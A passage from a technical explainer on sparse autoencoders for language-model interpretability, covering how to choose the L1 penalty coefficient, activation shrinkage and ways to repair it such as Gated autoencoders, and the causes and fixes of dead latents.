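One sign was dead latents. In the artificial data, these almost never occurred when the dictionary was no larger than the number of true features, but they began to appear when the dictionary or the coefficient became too large. The largest dictionary that could be trained with the largest coefficient without any dead latents was within the range where recovery was best.

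Flat stretches in the loss also indicated a good coefficient. As the coefficient increased, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant for a while and then jumped. The L1 term also had a flat stretch, then fell to zero because no latents were active. MMCS was high where the two stretches overlapped. This makes sense if the autoencoder has already found the true features, since a slightly larger penalty on activation then doesn't make a different code give a lower loss.

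Conjecture also measured the agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, on the theory that correct dictionaries would match each other while incorrect ones could differ in many ways. The explanatory post disagrees with Conjecture's interpretation of the result. Agreement seemed to be highest for a dictionary with only half as many latents as features, at a coefficient of about 0.18. The post suggests that a small dictionary learns the most common features, which larger dictionaries also contain. Agreement would then be a poor guide to dictionary size, although 0.18 is well within the good range for the coefficient.

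None of the three signals gave a clear answer on a language model with 31 million parameters. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, the combined losses had no obvious peak, and the dictionaries often did not match. Sharkey later suspected that these autoencoders had not been trained for long enough. A follow-up on a much smaller language model produced plots closer to those from the artificial data. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* left out the combined-loss plot because, according to its discussion, the plot made full and partial recovery hard to tell apart.

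*Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* reproduces the result on artificial data and mentions two other replications. The result is therefore fairly well supported, but it is less clear that the signals can be used to find a good λ for a large language model.

### The frontier in language models

Without known features, the usual approach is to plot reconstruction quality against L0 for a range of λ. The result is the sparsity–reconstruction frontier. One measure of quality is the normalised error, which divides the squared error by the size of the data. Another is loss recovered, which depends on how well the language model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations:

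loss recovered = (loss with activations removed − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with activations removed − original loss).

Loss recovered is 1 if the reconstructions don't raise the loss and 0 if they are no better than removing the activations. A given rise in loss lowers the score less when removing the activations is more damaging. Cunningham and colleagues found that using reconstructions at one layer of Pythia-70M raised its perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by 0.47. If removing the activations raised the loss by 5, loss recovered would be 91%, but if removing them raised it by only 1, loss recovered would be 53%. Percentages from different layers are therefore hard to compare.

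When Cunningham and colleagues varied λ, they found a smooth trade-off between the number of active latents and the unexplained variance, with no "bump" or "knee" to suggest a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments. In their interpretability tests, they used a coefficient of 0.00032 for MLP layers, less than half the value for the residual stream.

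Bricken and colleagues hoped to replace this judgement with a single number, the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, which in principle would be lowest for the best dictionary. But a lower total did not generally mean that the latents seemed more interpretable. Autoencoders with hundreds of active latents and a low error could score better than sparser ones with a higher error. Instead, they examined samples of latents, checked the reconstruction error, and tested their methods on toy models. They also found it very useful to check how many latents were alive and how often each was active, typically with a histogram of activation frequencies.

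Anthropic's April 2024 update gives results for three values of λ on three sets of activations. Every autoencoder has 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps:

| Activations | λ | L0 | L1 norm | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 17.2 | 0.031 | 0.983 |
| | 5 | 38.7 | 11.6 | 0.066 | 0.964 |
| | 10 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 0.131 | 0.914 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 95.0 | 0.068 | 0.968 |
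| | 5 | 69.9 | 56.9 | 0.125 | 0.929 |
| | 10 | 26.5 | 39.4 | 0.185 | 0.884 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.095 | 0.957 |
| | 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.163 | 0.904 |
| | 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 0.255 | 0.839 |

On the one-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 5 removes 61 active latents per token and lowers loss recovered by 1.9 percentage points. Raising it from 5 to 10 removes only 19 more but lowers loss recovered by another 5 points, so each latent removed reduces it about nine times as much. Even with scaled inputs, λ isn't a reliable guide to L0, which ranges from 33 to 70 in the table at λ = 5.

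### Why the lowest loss doesn't settle it

It might seem that one could simply choose the λ with the lowest training loss. But λ is part of the loss, so changing it changes the yardstick. The one-layer results illustrate this. If that layer has 512 neurons, as in Bricken and colleagues' model, the squared length of an input averages about 512 after scaling, and the three squared errors are about 15.6, 33.8 and 67.2. We can then compute the loss of each autoencoder with all three values of λ:

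| λ used to compute the loss | Trained with λ = 2 | Trained with λ = 5 | Trained with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 57 | 81 |
| 5 | 102 | 92 | 103 |
| 10 | 188 | 150 | 138 |

Each autoencoder has the lowest loss of the three when the loss is computed with the λ it was trained on. Choosing λ by comparing their own training losses (50, 92 and 138) would always favour the smallest value, and λ = 0 most of all. Anthropic uses the loss to compare training methods at a fixed λ, but ultimately chooses the λ whose latents are most useful for interpretability.

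L0 is an unreliable measure in a different way, because a small difference in L0 between two autoencoders may mean very little. Anthropic describes cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. Very weakly active latents can explain this. Suppose 40 latents are active, of which 28 have activations that sum to 11.5 and the other 12 have activations of 0.005 each. Switching off the 12 weak ones lowers L0 by 30% but lowers the L1 norm by only 0.5% and barely affects the reconstruction.

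### Can the wrong sparsity produce the wrong latents?

A frontier plot shows the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as λ varies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that choosing λ is not a matter of taste. If L0 is too low, they say, the autoencoder leaves out some features and also learns directions that mix features together.

In one of their examples, two features are at right angles, each with strength 1. The first occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Only one latent may be active at a time. If it points exactly along the first feature, it misses the second whenever both occur, and the average squared error is 0.4. If it points along (0.83, 0.55), the error is 0.31 when the first feature is alone and 0.08 when both are present. The average falls to 0.15, so training on reconstruction favours the mixed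 direction.

They also proved a more general result for autoencoders with tied weights, no biases and a hard limit on the number of active latents. If more features are sometimes present than the limit allows, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so gradient descent would move away from it even if training started there.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also ran a larger experiment with 50 features in 100 dimensions, where an average of 11 features were active at a time. They used BatchTopK autoencoders, whose L0 can be set directly. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder recovered all the features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. Latents picked up positive components of features that often occurred with their own, and negative components of features that rarely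 did.

At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88. On a frontier plot, the correct dictionary would therefore look worse than the incorrect one. This also weakens the argument from the smooth curve that Cunningham and colleagues found, because if mixing keeps the error down when L0 is too low, the curve might have no visible knee even if there is a correct L0.

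Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to find a suitable L0 without knowing the features, which is to average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder columns. When many latents contain part of the same feature, their columns become more similar. For example, two otherwise perpendicular columns that each have a component of 0.3 along a third feature have a cosine similarity of 0.09. In the experiment with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true L0.

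On the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best around that L0. Most of the openly available autoencoders that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked have an L0 below 100, which they consider too low. But for one Gemma layer the average barely changed over a wide range of L0, so they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. There may not be one ideal L0, because at 750 some latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

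These experiments used BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, so the figure of 200 may not apply to the L1 design, which sets no hard limit on the number of active latents. But an L1 penalty rewards merging features that occur together, as in the earlier example of feature absorption, so I expect L1 autoencoders to have the same general problem.

More direct evidence comes from a 2024 progress update by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. To compare the dictionaries of trained autoencoders at the same L0, the team discarded the encoders and used a separate algorithm to find a sparse code for each input. Dictionaries from autoencoders with a high L0 were better even when the algorithm could use only a few latents. On a one-layer model, the best dictionary came from an L1 autoencoder with an L0 of 99. It beat dictionaries from much sparser autoencoders even at the sparser autoencoders' own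 L0.

The comparison used loss recovered, so it doesn't show that the better dictionaries were closer to the model's features. Still, it suggests that the code's sparsity while the dictionary is being learned could be chosen separately from its sparsity when someone reads it, although λ normally sets both. One could train with a smaller λ and keep only the strongest latents afterwards.

### Changing λ during training

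Anthropic's recipe increases λ linearly from 0 to its final value over the first 5% of training, or 10,000 of 200,000 steps. Applying the full penalty from the start could push many latents to zero permanently before they had learned a useful direction.

Raising λ from zero may have another advantage, because the autoencoder then approaches its final sparsity from the dense side. That direction worked better in an experiment in *Sparse but Wrong*. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to the correct value of 11, the autoencoder still learned the right features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

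It is also possible to adjust λ automatically. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a set of tests on artificial data, wanted to compare different designs at the same L0. For L1 autoencoders, they raised λ gradually over the first third of training and then let a controller take over. After each batch, it updates a running average of L0 and multiplies λ by 1 + Δ if L0 is above the target, or by 1 − Δ if it is below, where

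Δ = 0.0003 × tanh(10 × |L0 − target| / target).

If L0 is already moving towards the target, the controller makes Δ a hundred times smaller to avoid overshooting. λ can change by at most 0.03% per step, so doubling it takes at least 2,300 steps. With the gradual start, the L1 autoencoders had no problems with dead latents in these tests.

The controller removes the need to search for λ, but the user must still choose L0, which is easier to interpret. On the same artificial data, a higher L0 made latents detect more occurrences of their features but also produced more false positives. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had earlier tried to choose L0 automatically by minimising the similarity between decoder columns during training. This worked well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on real ones.

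*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses a different rule for autoencoders that keep the k largest latents and also have a sparsity penalty. It selects the λ whose latents score highest for responding to a single concept, as long as reconstruction error is no higher than without the penalty. That condition would not work for a plain L1 autoencoder, because any useful penalty makes its reconstruction worse, so one would have to set an acceptable error in advance.

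Simple searches are still in use. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tried four values between 0.0001 and 0.005 for a ReLU autoencoder and chose 0.001. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, this value gave an average L0 between 219 and 301, out of 114,688 latents.

### A practical procedure

For an L1 autoencoder on a new set of activations, the evidence supports something like this:

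1. Multiply all the activation vectors by one constant so that their average length is √n. Record the constant, and whether the loss sums or averages the squared error.
2. Train small autoencoders with λ = 2, 5 and 10, starting each at λ = 0 and raising it gradually. If the code averages the error over dimensions, divide these values by n. Add smaller or larger values if L0 ends up in the thousands or close to zero.
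3. For each run, record L0, the L1 norm, the normalised error, loss recovered and the number of dead latents, and plot how often each latent is active. Don't compare the total losses of runs with different λ.
4. Compute the average absolute cosine between decoder columns. If it rises sharply below some L0, be suspicious of the runs below that point.
5. Read a random sample of latents from each remaining run, including their weak activations, and test the latents on the task they are for. If two runs do about equally well, choose the one with the smaller λ, since it is easier to drop weak latents later than to repair a dictionary that was too sparse.
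6. Train the full-size autoencoder with the chosen λ, and check L0 again. A different layer, dictionary size or training length may need a new search. To compare designs at the same L0, use a controller or interpolate between several runs.

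## How much does the penalty shrink activations, and can that be repaired?

Even with a well-chosen λ, the L1 penalty makes the activations of active latents too small. This is called shrinkage, or feature suppression. It worsens reconstructions and distorts any analysis that compares how strongly different latents activate.

### A fixed deduction from every latent

Suppose an activation vector contains one feature of strength g, and the autoencoder has a latent whose decoder column points in that feature's direction. Soft thresholding gives the best value for the latent as g − λ/2, or zero if g is below λ/2. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' example, g and λ are both 1, so the autoencoder reconstructs ½ instead of 1.

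The best value does not depend on how often the feature occurs. If the feature is present on a share p of tokens, p multiplies both the average error and the average penalty.

Wright and Sharkey average the squared error over d dimensions, so with their coefficient c the best value is g − cd/2. For c = 0.002 and d = 512, every active latent loses 0.512:

| True strength g | Best latent value | Share of the strength kept |
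|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.088 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.488 | 49% |
| 2 | 1.488 | 74% |
| 5 | 4.488 | 90% |
| 10 | 9.488 | 95% |

Because the deduction is the same for all strengths, weak features lose the largest share. The deduction also exaggerates relative differences between features. The latent for a feature of strength 2 is three times as large as the latent for a feature of strength 1, although the feature is only twice as strong.

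The deduction is exactly λ/2 only if the active directions are at right angles. The LASSO always leaves an error of λ/2 along each active direction, but when directions overlap, raising one latent also reduces the error along the others. If k latents are active and every pair of their directions has a cosine of ρ, each latent loses

(λ/2) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With 45 active latents whose directions have pairwise cosines of 0.1, each activation shrinks by about 0.095 instead of 0.512. If two latents have directions with a cosine of −0.6, each activation shrinks by 1.28, as long as both stay active. The simple formula is therefore a guide to the size of the effect, but it can't be used to correct the activations of a real dictionary.

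### A repair that leaves the encoder alone

Wright and Sharkey looked for shrinkage in Pythia-70M. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after each of the model's six layers, using six passes over 100 million tokens of web text. Between 13 and 81 latents were active per token. The reconstructions were on average 84 to 89% as long as the inputs in the first five layers, and 99.5% as long in the last.

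To repair these autoencoders, Wright and Sharkey multiplied each latent by a new learned scale factor and trained again without the L1 penalty. They had to freeze the encoder, because training any part of it, even just its bias, made many more latents active. This is expected, since without the penalty nothing keeps a latent at zero if activating it lowers the error. With the encoder frozen, the same latents are active on the same tokens as before, so L0 cannot change.

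They compared three versions of the repair with simply continuing the original training. The perplexity gap in the table is the rise in the language model's perplexity when reconstructions replace its activations, and the figures are averages over the six layers:

| Method | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the original training | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Train the scale factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
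| Train the scale factors and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Train the scale factors and the whole decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The repair takes little training, since these versions converged within 20 to 30 million tokens. In the third layer, training the decoder lowered the perplexity from 85.3 to 75.2.

Using scale factors alone is the safest choice for interpretability because it leaves every decoder direction unchanged. Training the decoder also rotates its columns. The average cosine between old and new columns was 0.983, or about 11 degrees, so someone who has already interpreted a latent by its decoder direction may need to check it again.

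Training the whole decoder probably corrects more than shrinkage. The last layer's reconstructions were already nearly as long as its inputs, yet their error fell by 12%, the most of any layer. In the first layer, the repair raised the reconstructions' average length from 89% to 98% of the input's, but the error fell by only 3%.

### Why did frequent latents need more correction?

According to the formula, the repair should add about the same amount to every latent, however strongly or often it activates. Wright and Sharkey tested this on the fifth layer, leaving out latents that were practically dead.

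The prediction about strength held up fairly well. Weaker latents tended to get larger scale factors, with a correlation of −0.71 between the scale factor and the logarithm of the latent's average strength. The absolute increase in the latent's value had almost no correlation with that logarithm (−0.08).

The prediction about frequency was wrong. Latents that were active more often had larger scale factors (a correlation of 0.79) and larger absolute increases (0.57). After controlling for strength, both correlations were about 0.65. The penalty had therefore suppressed frequent but weak latents the most.

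Wright and Sharkey did have a separate reason to think that frequency matters, called regression dilution. In statistics, this means that noise in a predictor makes its estimated coefficient too small. Here the noise comes from the encoder, which sometimes activates a latent because of a similar feature nearby. For example, suppose a latent correctly has the value 1 whenever its feature is present at strength 1, but also has the value 0.5 on 100 tokens where the feature is absent. If the feature is present on another 100 tokens, the multiplier that gives the lowest squared error is

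100 / (100 + 100 × 0.5²) = 0.8.

The autoencoder would therefore reconstruct the feature at 80% of its strength even without a sparsity penalty. If the feature were present on 10,000 tokens, the best multiplier would be 0.998. Dilution is stronger for rarer features because false alarms make up a larger share of their latents' activations.

Retraining the decoder cannot fix this, because 0.8 is already the best multiplier for such a noisy latent, so Wright and Sharkey still expected the size of the repair not to depend on frequency. Dilution would make *rare* latents too small, but the repair raised the frequent ones most. Dilution may explain some of the error that remained after the repair, but not the correlation they found, and they offered no other explanation.

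### Refitting after the LASSO

Statisticians have a similar repair for the LASSO. They use the LASSO only to select variables, then re-estimate the coefficients of those variables by ordinary least squares, with no penalty. In *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010) proved that refitting reduces the bias and that, as data increases, its error shrinks at least as fast as the LASSO's. This is true even if the LASSO misses some relevant variables, because those tend to have small coefficients. If the LASSO selects all the relevant variables and few others, refitting is strictly better.

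Wright and Sharkey cite this work as a precedent, but their repair is more limited. They learned one scale factor per latent for all tokens, whereas an autoencoder produces new coefficients for each token. A single factor cannot undo a subtraction, because weak activations need a larger factor than strong ones. If a feature has strength 1 on one token and 5 on another, the shrunken values are 0.488 and 4.488, and restoring them would take factors of 2.05 and 1.11. The best compromise, 1.125, gives 0.55 and 5.05, so the strong activation is about right but the weak one is only slightly more than half of what it should be.

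A closer equivalent is to refit the active latents separately for each token, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* does. The procedure fixes which latents are active and adjusts their values to minimise squared error, without letting any become negative. The values rose on average in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest latents and have no L1 penalty. This is good evidence that the penalty causes the shrinkage. Refitting also improved the ReLU autoencoders' reconstructions and the language model's predictions, but it closed only part of the gap to TopK.

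Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. With about four active latents per input, refitting cut the L1 autoencoder's squared error by 91.2% and raised the values of its active latents by 22.5% on average. The 22.5% increase is the better measure of shrinkage here, because refitting each input separately corrects every kind of mistake in the latents' values, including those that are as often too high as too low. The same procedure cut the TopK autoencoder's error by 64.8%, although its latents fell by only 0.05% on average.

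Refitting can also lower the reconstruction error without bringing the values closer to the features' true strengths. *Trust, but verify* (2013) finds that least-squares refitting can do harm when the variables are highly correlated and many of them are relevant. Trained dictionaries often meet both conditions, and refitting then amplifies noise, just as separate encoder rows do for similar features. This mainly affects token-by-token refitting, because a scale factor learned from millions of tokens averages out most of the noise.

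The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends choosing the penalty for the LASSO and the refit together, instead of tuning it for the LASSO alone and then refitting. For autoencoders, this would mean repairing each one before comparing values of λ. Part of the error at a large λ is shrinkage, which the repair reduces, so the best λ may be higher after repair than before.

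### A fairer measure of the bias

The length of a reconstruction is a misleading measure of shrinkage, because a reconstruction can also be short when it is missing part of the input. Suppose x = (2, 2) and the only latent has the direction (1, 0). Even with no penalty and the latent at exactly the right value, the best reconstruction is (2, 0), which is 71% as long as x.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the final version of their paper on the Gated autoencoder, use a measure that avoids this problem. Their relative reconstruction bias, γ, is the number by which one should divide all the reconstructions to minimise the average squared error. Solving for it gives

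γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂·x],

where E stands for the average over the data. An unbiased autoencoder has γ = 1, and shrinkage makes γ smaller. In the example, γ is 4/4 = 1. If a penalty with λ = 1 reduced the latent from 2 to 1.5, γ would be 2.25/3 = 0.75. (The paper's first version contained an error in the derivation of γ, which the final version corrects.)

When γ = 1, the average squared length of the reconstructions equals that of the inputs minus the average squared error. Even without shrinkage, then, an imperfect autoencoder's reconstructions have a smaller average squared length than its inputs. Wright and Sharkey's 84 to 89% may therefore partly reflect reconstruction error rather than shrinkage. After they retrained the decoder without a penalty, the average lengths in the first five layers were still 92 to 98% of the inputs'. If that retraining removed all the bias, between about a fifth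 and just over half of the original shortfall was not due to shrinkage.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured γ for many autoencoders on Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B, which are much larger models than Pythia-70M. The results for the attention output in layer 20 of Gemma-7B show the pattern clearly. Each row compares an ordinary L1 autoencoder with a Gated one of similar L0:

| L0, ordinary | γ, ordinary | Loss recovered, ordinary | L0, Gated | γ, Gated | Loss recovered, Gated |
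|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 | 0.715 | 69.0% | 10.1 | 0.997 | 84.0% |
| 25.1 | 0.786 | 83.0% | 22.8 | 1.009 | 88.2% |
| 50.3 | 0.841 | 89.5% | 55.2 | 0.994 | 92.7% |
| 97.3 | 0.878 | 92.5% | 89.1 | 0.999 | 94.4% |

The ordinary autoencoders trained with larger λ had lower L0 and shrank activations more, as the theory predicts. Shrinkage also depends on where the activations come from. In Pythia-2.8B, γ was between 0.92 and 1.02 for the residual stream, but between 0.75 and 0.93 for attention outputs, apart from one run with almost no active latents. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) tested autoencoders on two models trained on game transcripts and found a γ of around 0.98 for chess and around 0.80 for Othello. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the models or the data.

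A few runs had a γ well above 1, which shrinkage cannot explain. Among the ordinary autoencoders, the highest γ was 2.18, on the residual stream of Gemma-7B, and fewer than 10% of that autoencoder's latents were alive. A training failure that lengthens the reconstructions could hide shrinkage, so a γ near 1 does not prove that an autoencoder is working well.

### Separating detection from magnitude

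Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that the encoder needs the L1 penalty to determine which latents are active, but that the penalty only does harm when the encoder estimates how active they are. Their Gated autoencoder therefore computes two numbers for each latent:

1. The gate is π_i = w_i·(x − b_d) + b_gate,i. The latent is active only if this is positive.
2. The magnitude is ReLU(r_i w_i·(x − b_d) + b_mag,i), where r_i is a positive scale factor. If the gate is positive, this is the latent's value.

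The gate and the magnitude use the same encoder row w_i, so the design needs only two extra numbers per latent. In the earlier example, w_i could be the feature's direction, with a gate bias of −0.512, r_i = 1 and no magnitude bias. A feature of strength 0.4 would still leave the latent inactive, but one of strength 0.6 would now give an activation of 0.6 instead of 0.088. An ordinary ReLU encoder cannot do this, because any bias that raises the active values also lowers the threshold.

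The loss has three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(π_i) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖².

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second applies the L1 penalty to the gates but not to the magnitudes. The third is the error of a second reconstruction, x̂_gate, which uses the positive gate values as if they were the latents. This term is needed because switching a gate on or off is a jump with no useful gradient, so the first term cannot train the gate's threshold. The penalty still shrinks the gate values, but they serve only to select latents. The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that this shrinkage does not affect the dictionary. When the researchers let this term train the decoder as well, performance got worse.

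As the table shows, this removes nearly all of the bias. The second reconstruction increases the compute for each training step by 50%, so the researchers gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents to make the comparison fair.

### How much of the reconstruction gap is shrinkage?

The Gated autoencoders in the table are unbiased and recover more of the loss, but the lack of bias may not be the main reason they recover more. To separate the two effects, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took ordinary L1 autoencoders trained on a one-layer model and froze their encoder and decoder directions. They then learned only a scale factor and a shift for each latent's magnitude, while the original encoder still determined which latents were active. The result has the same form as a Gated autoencoder. It can add back a constant as well as multiply, so it avoids the main weakness of Wright and Sharkey's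 scale factors.

This removed the shrinkage but accounted for only a small part of the Gated autoencoder's advantage. The researchers concluded that most of the gain came from better encoder and decoder directions. When they replaced the encoders with an iterative algorithm that searches for a good sparse code, the best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best ordinary one, which suggests that the gain came mainly from the encoder.

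Removing a bias of 15 or 20% has a much smaller effect on the squared error. If the correctly scaled reconstructions account for a share V of the inputs' squared length, then rescaling all the shrunken reconstructions by the same factor lowers the error by V(1 − γ)² of that squared length. With γ = 0.85 and V = 0.8, the error falls from 21.8% to 20%, a relative improvement of 8%, which is close to what Wright and Sharkey found.

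The simple theory predicts a larger effect. In the third layer of Pythia-70M, about 45 latents were active per token. If their directions were perpendicular and each latent had lost 0.512, shrinkage alone would have produced an average squared error of 45 × 0.512²/512 = 0.023, more than half of the total of 0.043. Retraining the decoder removed only 0.005. Part of the difference arises because rescaling activations cannot restore a constant subtracted from them. Overlap between the active directions could explain much of the rest, since an average cosine of 0.1 would reduce the predicted error to about 0.004. This explanation is untested because nobody has reported the cosine for these autoencoders.

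For Pythia-70M, correcting the latents' magnitudes removes about 6% of the squared error and 16% of the perplexity gap, and retraining the decoder raises these figures to 9% and 24%. Most of the reconstruction gap has other causes. The penalty may still cause some of it, because the L1 term also influences which directions the autoencoder learns and which latents it activates. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can only partly undo this, since retraining all the weights without a penalty would destroy the sparsity.

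*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) considers a different kind of fine-tuning, which trains the autoencoder to preserve the language model's predictions instead of its activations. The paper suggests two possible reasons why ReLU autoencoders may have more to gain from this than TopK ones. Shrinkage may have led them to learn different and less faithful latents, or, more simply, they may start with worse reconstructions.

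## Why do some latents stop firing?

The L1 penalty can also make a latent stop firing permanently. Researchers call a latent dead if it is not active on any input in a large sample, such as 10 million tokens. Dead latents use memory and computation but contribute nothing to the dictionary. In January 2024 Anthropic reported that the share of dead latents grows with the size of the autoencoder and can easily exceed half in very large ones, even if training resets dead latents.

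### How the penalty switches a latent off

An active latent grows only if the remaining error has a component greater than λ/2 along the latent's direction. Suppose λ is 5, the n-dimensional inputs have an average length of √n, and a new latent has a random direction. Even if the error is the whole input, its component along that direction is typically only about 1, well below the threshold of 2.5. With a matching encoder row and no bias, the latent is active on about half of all tokens. If the inputs' components along its direction are roughly normally distributed, the penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy on 99% of those tokens.

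Each of these tokens lowers the encoder bias, so the latent becomes active less often. Its decoder column may still turn towards something useful, such as a feature that often has a strength of 6. If it doesn't, other latents gradually account for the remaining error, and nothing makes this one fire more often again. Once its input to the ReLU is negative on all the data, it gets no gradient. In Nanda's replication, the first few autoencoders had too large an L1 coefficient, and almost all their latents died.

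The Adam optimiser can make this worse, because its running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient both decay towards zero while a latent is inactive. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, one active batch after a long inactive period moves each weight by about 3 times the learning rate immediately, and by about 32 times in total once the following steps are included, almost regardless of the gradient's size. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how such a large update can immediately make the latent inactive again. They also cite evidence that a version of Adam that skips zero gradients substantially reduces how many latents die.

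### The latents that almost never fire

Some latents still fire, but very rarely. When Bricken and colleagues plotted how often each latent was active, many of the histograms had two peaks. In one run, the peaks were at about one token in 100,000 and one in ten million. Almost all the latents in the more active group were interpretable, but almost none of those in the less active group were. The researchers called the less active group the ultralow density cluster, and in very wide autoencoders it contained most of the latents.

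Nanda found a similar cluster, with about 60% of his 16,384 latents active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Removing them lowered the share of loss recovered only slightly, from 92% to 91%. The encoder rows of 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average encoder row, but their decoder columns pointed in many different directions. On one input, 95% of the cluster fired at once. An autoencoder trained from another random seed had a cluster with nearly the same encoder direction (a cosine similarity of 0.96), so Nanda guessed that the direction reflected something real about the language model.

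Anthropic's February 2024 update offers a simpler explanation, based on the side effect of the pre-encoder bias described earlier. The latents in the cluster put almost all their encoder weight on weakly active neurons, whose nearly constant inputs act as an extra negative bias. For example, an input of −0.1 with an encoder weight of 2 lowers the latent's reading by 0.2.

The latents that stop firing have similar encoder rows because of the L1 penalty. When a latent never finds a useful direction, its gradient comes mostly from this penalty. Nearly constant inputs then push its encoder weights the same way each time, while inputs that vary push them in different directions on different tokens. The nearly constant inputs depend on the language model and the bias, so a new random seed doesn't change them much. This effect doesn't make the decoder columns similar, because their gradients depend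 on the remaining error for the few tokens that activate each latent.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that these latents were still in the process of dying. A latent learns only when it is active, so dying slows as the latent fires less often. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that longer training killed more of the cluster. It could also explain why a new cluster formed around a different direction when Nanda forced the encoder rows to be orthogonal to the shared one. There may be several directions in which an encoder row can keep its latent inactive on nearly all the data.

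Anthropic concluded that the L1 penalty made latents stop firing before they had learned a useful direction. If so, the cluster is a by-product of training, and we can learn little from it about the language model's features.

### Resampling and ghost gradients

Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling them. They did this after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps:

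1. Find the latents that have not been active in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the loss on 819,200 random inputs, and pick one input for each dead latent, with a probability proportional to the squared loss.
3. Set the latent's decoder column to that input, scaled to length 1.
4. Point the encoder row in the same direction, with a fifth of the average length of live rows, and set the encoder bias to zero.
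5. Reset Adam's running averages for these weights.

A resampled latent starts by pointing at something the autoencoder reconstructs badly, so it can reduce more error to offset the penalty. This worked better than giving dead latents new random weights, which suggests that a poor starting direction is part of why latents stop firing. But resampling also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge.

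It also missed the ultralow density cluster. The 12,500 steps cover about 102 million activation vectors, so a latent active on one in ten million of them would fire about ten times and count as alive.

In January 2024, Anthropic introduced ghost gradients, a method meant to revive dead latents at each training step. It runs the dead latents separately, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU, so that even a latent with a negative input has a positive output and a gradient. It then scales their combined output to half the length of the error left by the live latents. An extra loss term, rescaled to match the ordinary reconstruction loss, trains the dead latents to predict that error. This left very few dead latents, often none, but roughly doubled the computation.

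Anthropic soon became less enthusiastic about ghost gradients. Its February update reported a large improvement on one-layer models but little difference on larger ones. The update also described a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so all latents received ghost gradients. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, possibly because ghost gradients help most at the very beginning, before the latents have learned useful directions. By March, after other changes and bug fixes, the team no longer saw a meaningful benefit from its earlier interventions.

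### An L1 autoencoder with almost no dead latents

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe keeps the L1 penalty but leaves fewer than 1% of latents dead without resampling or ghost gradients. Initializing the encoder as the decoder's transpose, increasing λ gradually, using a low learning rate and leaving the decoder's column lengths unconstrained may all help, but the team did not test every change separately, so we don't know which helps most.

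A latent counts as dead here if it was inactive on 10 million samples. A latent that fires on one token in ten million has a 37% chance of counting as dead, so a cluster of latents with that firing rate could contain at most about 3% of all latents without pushing the dead share above 1%. A cluster that fires on one token in a million could be much larger, because nearly all its latents would count as alive.

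The result shows that a useful L1 penalty doesn't have to kill many latents. Autoencoders without an L1 penalty can also lose latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that TopK autoencoders lost up to 90% of their latents without countermeasures. When the encoder was initialized as the transpose of the decoder and an extra loss trained dead latents on the reconstruction error, only 7% of the latents in a 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that BatchTopK autoencoders lost latents at low L0 even with such a loss, although many of these latents still fired very occasionally.

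It is less clear whether the April result extends beyond several million latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive in an autoencoder trained by Templeton and colleagues.

### Latents that are dead from the start

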